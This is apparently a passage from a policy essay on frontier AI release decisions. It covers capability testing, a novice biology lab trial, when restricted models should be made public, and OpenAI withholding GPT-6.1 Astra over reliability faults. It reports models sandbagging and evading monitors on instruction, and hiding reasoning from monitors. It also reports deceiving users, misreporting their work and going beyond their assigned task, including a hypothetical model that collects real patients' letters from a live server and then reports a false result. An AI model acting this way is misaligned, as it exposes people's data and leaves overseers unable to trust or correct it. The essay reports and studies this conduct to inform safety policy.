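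Testers can also underestimate a model. An attacker may give it better tools, spend more money on it, or find a way of prompting it that nobody had thought of before release. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. It tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software it has, and would train the model further if it planned to publish the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full testing of a model's abilities among the features that different developers' policies share.

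A developer may have to act before it has proof, because a model that scores just below the threshold may really be above it if the tests missed some ability. OpenAI began treating Astra as a possible Critical model when it could no longer rule that level out, about a month before it was sure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had used the same approach for biology in 2025. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's hacking ability before release. The drawback of this caution is that some models will get extra restrictions they didn't need.

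A model might even do badly on purpose. OpenAI disclosed at the launch that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests unnoticed, could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. The test was artificial, and OpenAI didn't report that Astra had tried this unprompted. But the result makes a low score from a future model weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be. OpenAI's rules call for testing methods that overcome such behaviour or, failing that, a cautious estimate of the model's real ability.

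### A laboratory trial with novices

Getting a good answer about biology from a chatbot is very different from making an experiment work, so researchers have tried to measure the difference in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices either to work with AI models or to use the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic material.

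In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, or about four people against five. The trial therefore found no sign that the models turned novices into competent virologists. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

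The researchers also combined the tasks and estimated that AI help made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times as likely, so the help may have reduced their success. So few people finished the workflow that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate.

This is better evidence than a written exam because people had to physically do the work. It is reassuring about novices using models from mid-2025, and novice use is what OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 cover. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who matter more for the levels above, or about Fable 5 and Astra, which are a year newer.

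The delay is hard to avoid. The researchers needed a summer for the experiment and then several months to publish it, and by then developers had replaced the models. A developer can't sensibly hold every model for that long. Instead, it could run an occasional trial to check its cheaper tests. If a model scores very well on written questions about laboratory work but novices who use it do no better than those without it, the questions are measuring the wrong thing, and the developer should stop using them to decide on releases.

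### When should a restricted model become public?

Developers that restrict a model to give defenders a head start need a way to decide when the head start is over. The obvious measure is how many systems have installed the patches. A browser company can count its updated copies, but clinics that still run an old version of their appointment software are hard to count, so the developer would have to estimate their number from a sample.

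Waiting until every system is safe would mean waiting forever, but each extra month of waiting helps less. Suppose defenders start with 1,000 known flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every two months. They fix 500 in the first two months, 125 in months five and six, and only about 62 in months seven and eight. The restriction keeps hurting the defenders who don't have the model. If every two months of restriction harms them as much as 100 open flaws would, the developer should release the model after six months, even though 125 flaws are still open.

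Progress on safeguards could justify an earlier release. The developer should judge that progress by how well the version it plans to sell holds up when skilled outsiders try to bypass its safeguards, not by how many months it has spent on them. AISI had about two days with Fable 5's final safeguards before the launch. A developer could instead promise outsiders several weeks, and release the model only if they found no bypass that worked across a whole attack. That would delay the release a little, but the developer could fix what they found before any customer was affected.

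Rival models can also justify a release, because they can make a restriction pointless without making the world safer. Earlier estimates suggest that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. If one does, the developer may as well release its own model with safeguards, even if many patches are missing. It should first check that the rival model can do the same work. Similar scores on a test where both models are near the maximum aren't enough, as the comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed.

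A fixed review date is useful because a developer can always find a reason to wait longer, particularly when its partners like having the model to themselves. Suppose Anthropic had announced in April that it would review the restriction on 1 July. It would then have had to either release the model that day or publish the number of open flaws, the results of its safeguard tests and a new date. The date should force the company to explain a delay but not to release the model, since a model doesn't become safer just because time has passed.

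The same conditions should also determine when public access is withdrawn. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that the developer can't block within a few days, only selected users should have access to the model until the developer can block it. An agreed severity score, like the one that Anthropic is drafting, would help to decide when this is necessary. Developers can't withdraw open weights once they have published them, so a developer that plans to do so should meet a higher standard than one that hosts its model.

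### GPT-6.1 Astra and reliability

Even without malicious users, a model can be unfit for release because it doesn't do what honest users ask. OpenAI decided in September that this was true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the tests, cited in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

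Suppose the programmer at the appointment-software company asks such a model to test a copy of her program. The copy is slow to respond, so the model tests the live server instead and collects real patients' letters. Then it reports that it finished the test on the copy. An identity check would have admitted the programmer because she has permission to do security work, and a filter for dangerous requests should not have blocked her request because she asked for nothing wrong.

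Restricting the model to large organisations wouldn't solve this problem either. A bank may be better at noticing the mistake, but it also gives the model access to more valuable systems. Reliability therefore needs its own test, which a model should have to pass before it is released to selected partners or the public. OpenAI already requires protection against misbehaviour by the model itself, as well as against malicious users, when it uses a model rated High for cybersecurity internally on a large scale.

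Jain described a trade-off that makes the test difficult to set. A model that stops at every obstacle is safe but lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. But persistence also leads a model to look for ways around restrictions on its access. A developer could measure both by giving the model some impossible tasks, where it should say that they can't be done, and others that it could complete with a little more effort.

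OpenAI had tried something like the first half of this with the original Astra, giving it the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and leaving tempting security systems within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, also evaluated Astra's alignment, meaning whether it acts as people intend. Yet the next version did worse on staying in scope and on honesty. Developers should therefore repeat the tests for every update rather than assume that a model will be reliable because the previous one was.

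Even a very low failure rate can be too high for a popular product. If a public model acted outside its permitted limits as rarely as GPT-6 Cyber did in testing (0.07% of runs), a million security tasks would produce about 700 incidents. A few security teams might be able to review all of their incidents, but most members of the public would never notice theirs. A reasonable threshold would therefore depend on the number of tasks, what the model can access and whether someone is monitoring it.

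Monitoring models is also getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors in tests, the model sometimes succeeded. Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in most tests, but a future model that did break them might be harder to catch.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stricter release process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before customers get it. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and wants stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It accepts that this slows down releases. The clearest example so far is GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product that OpenAI held back for a fault unrelated to who its customers were.
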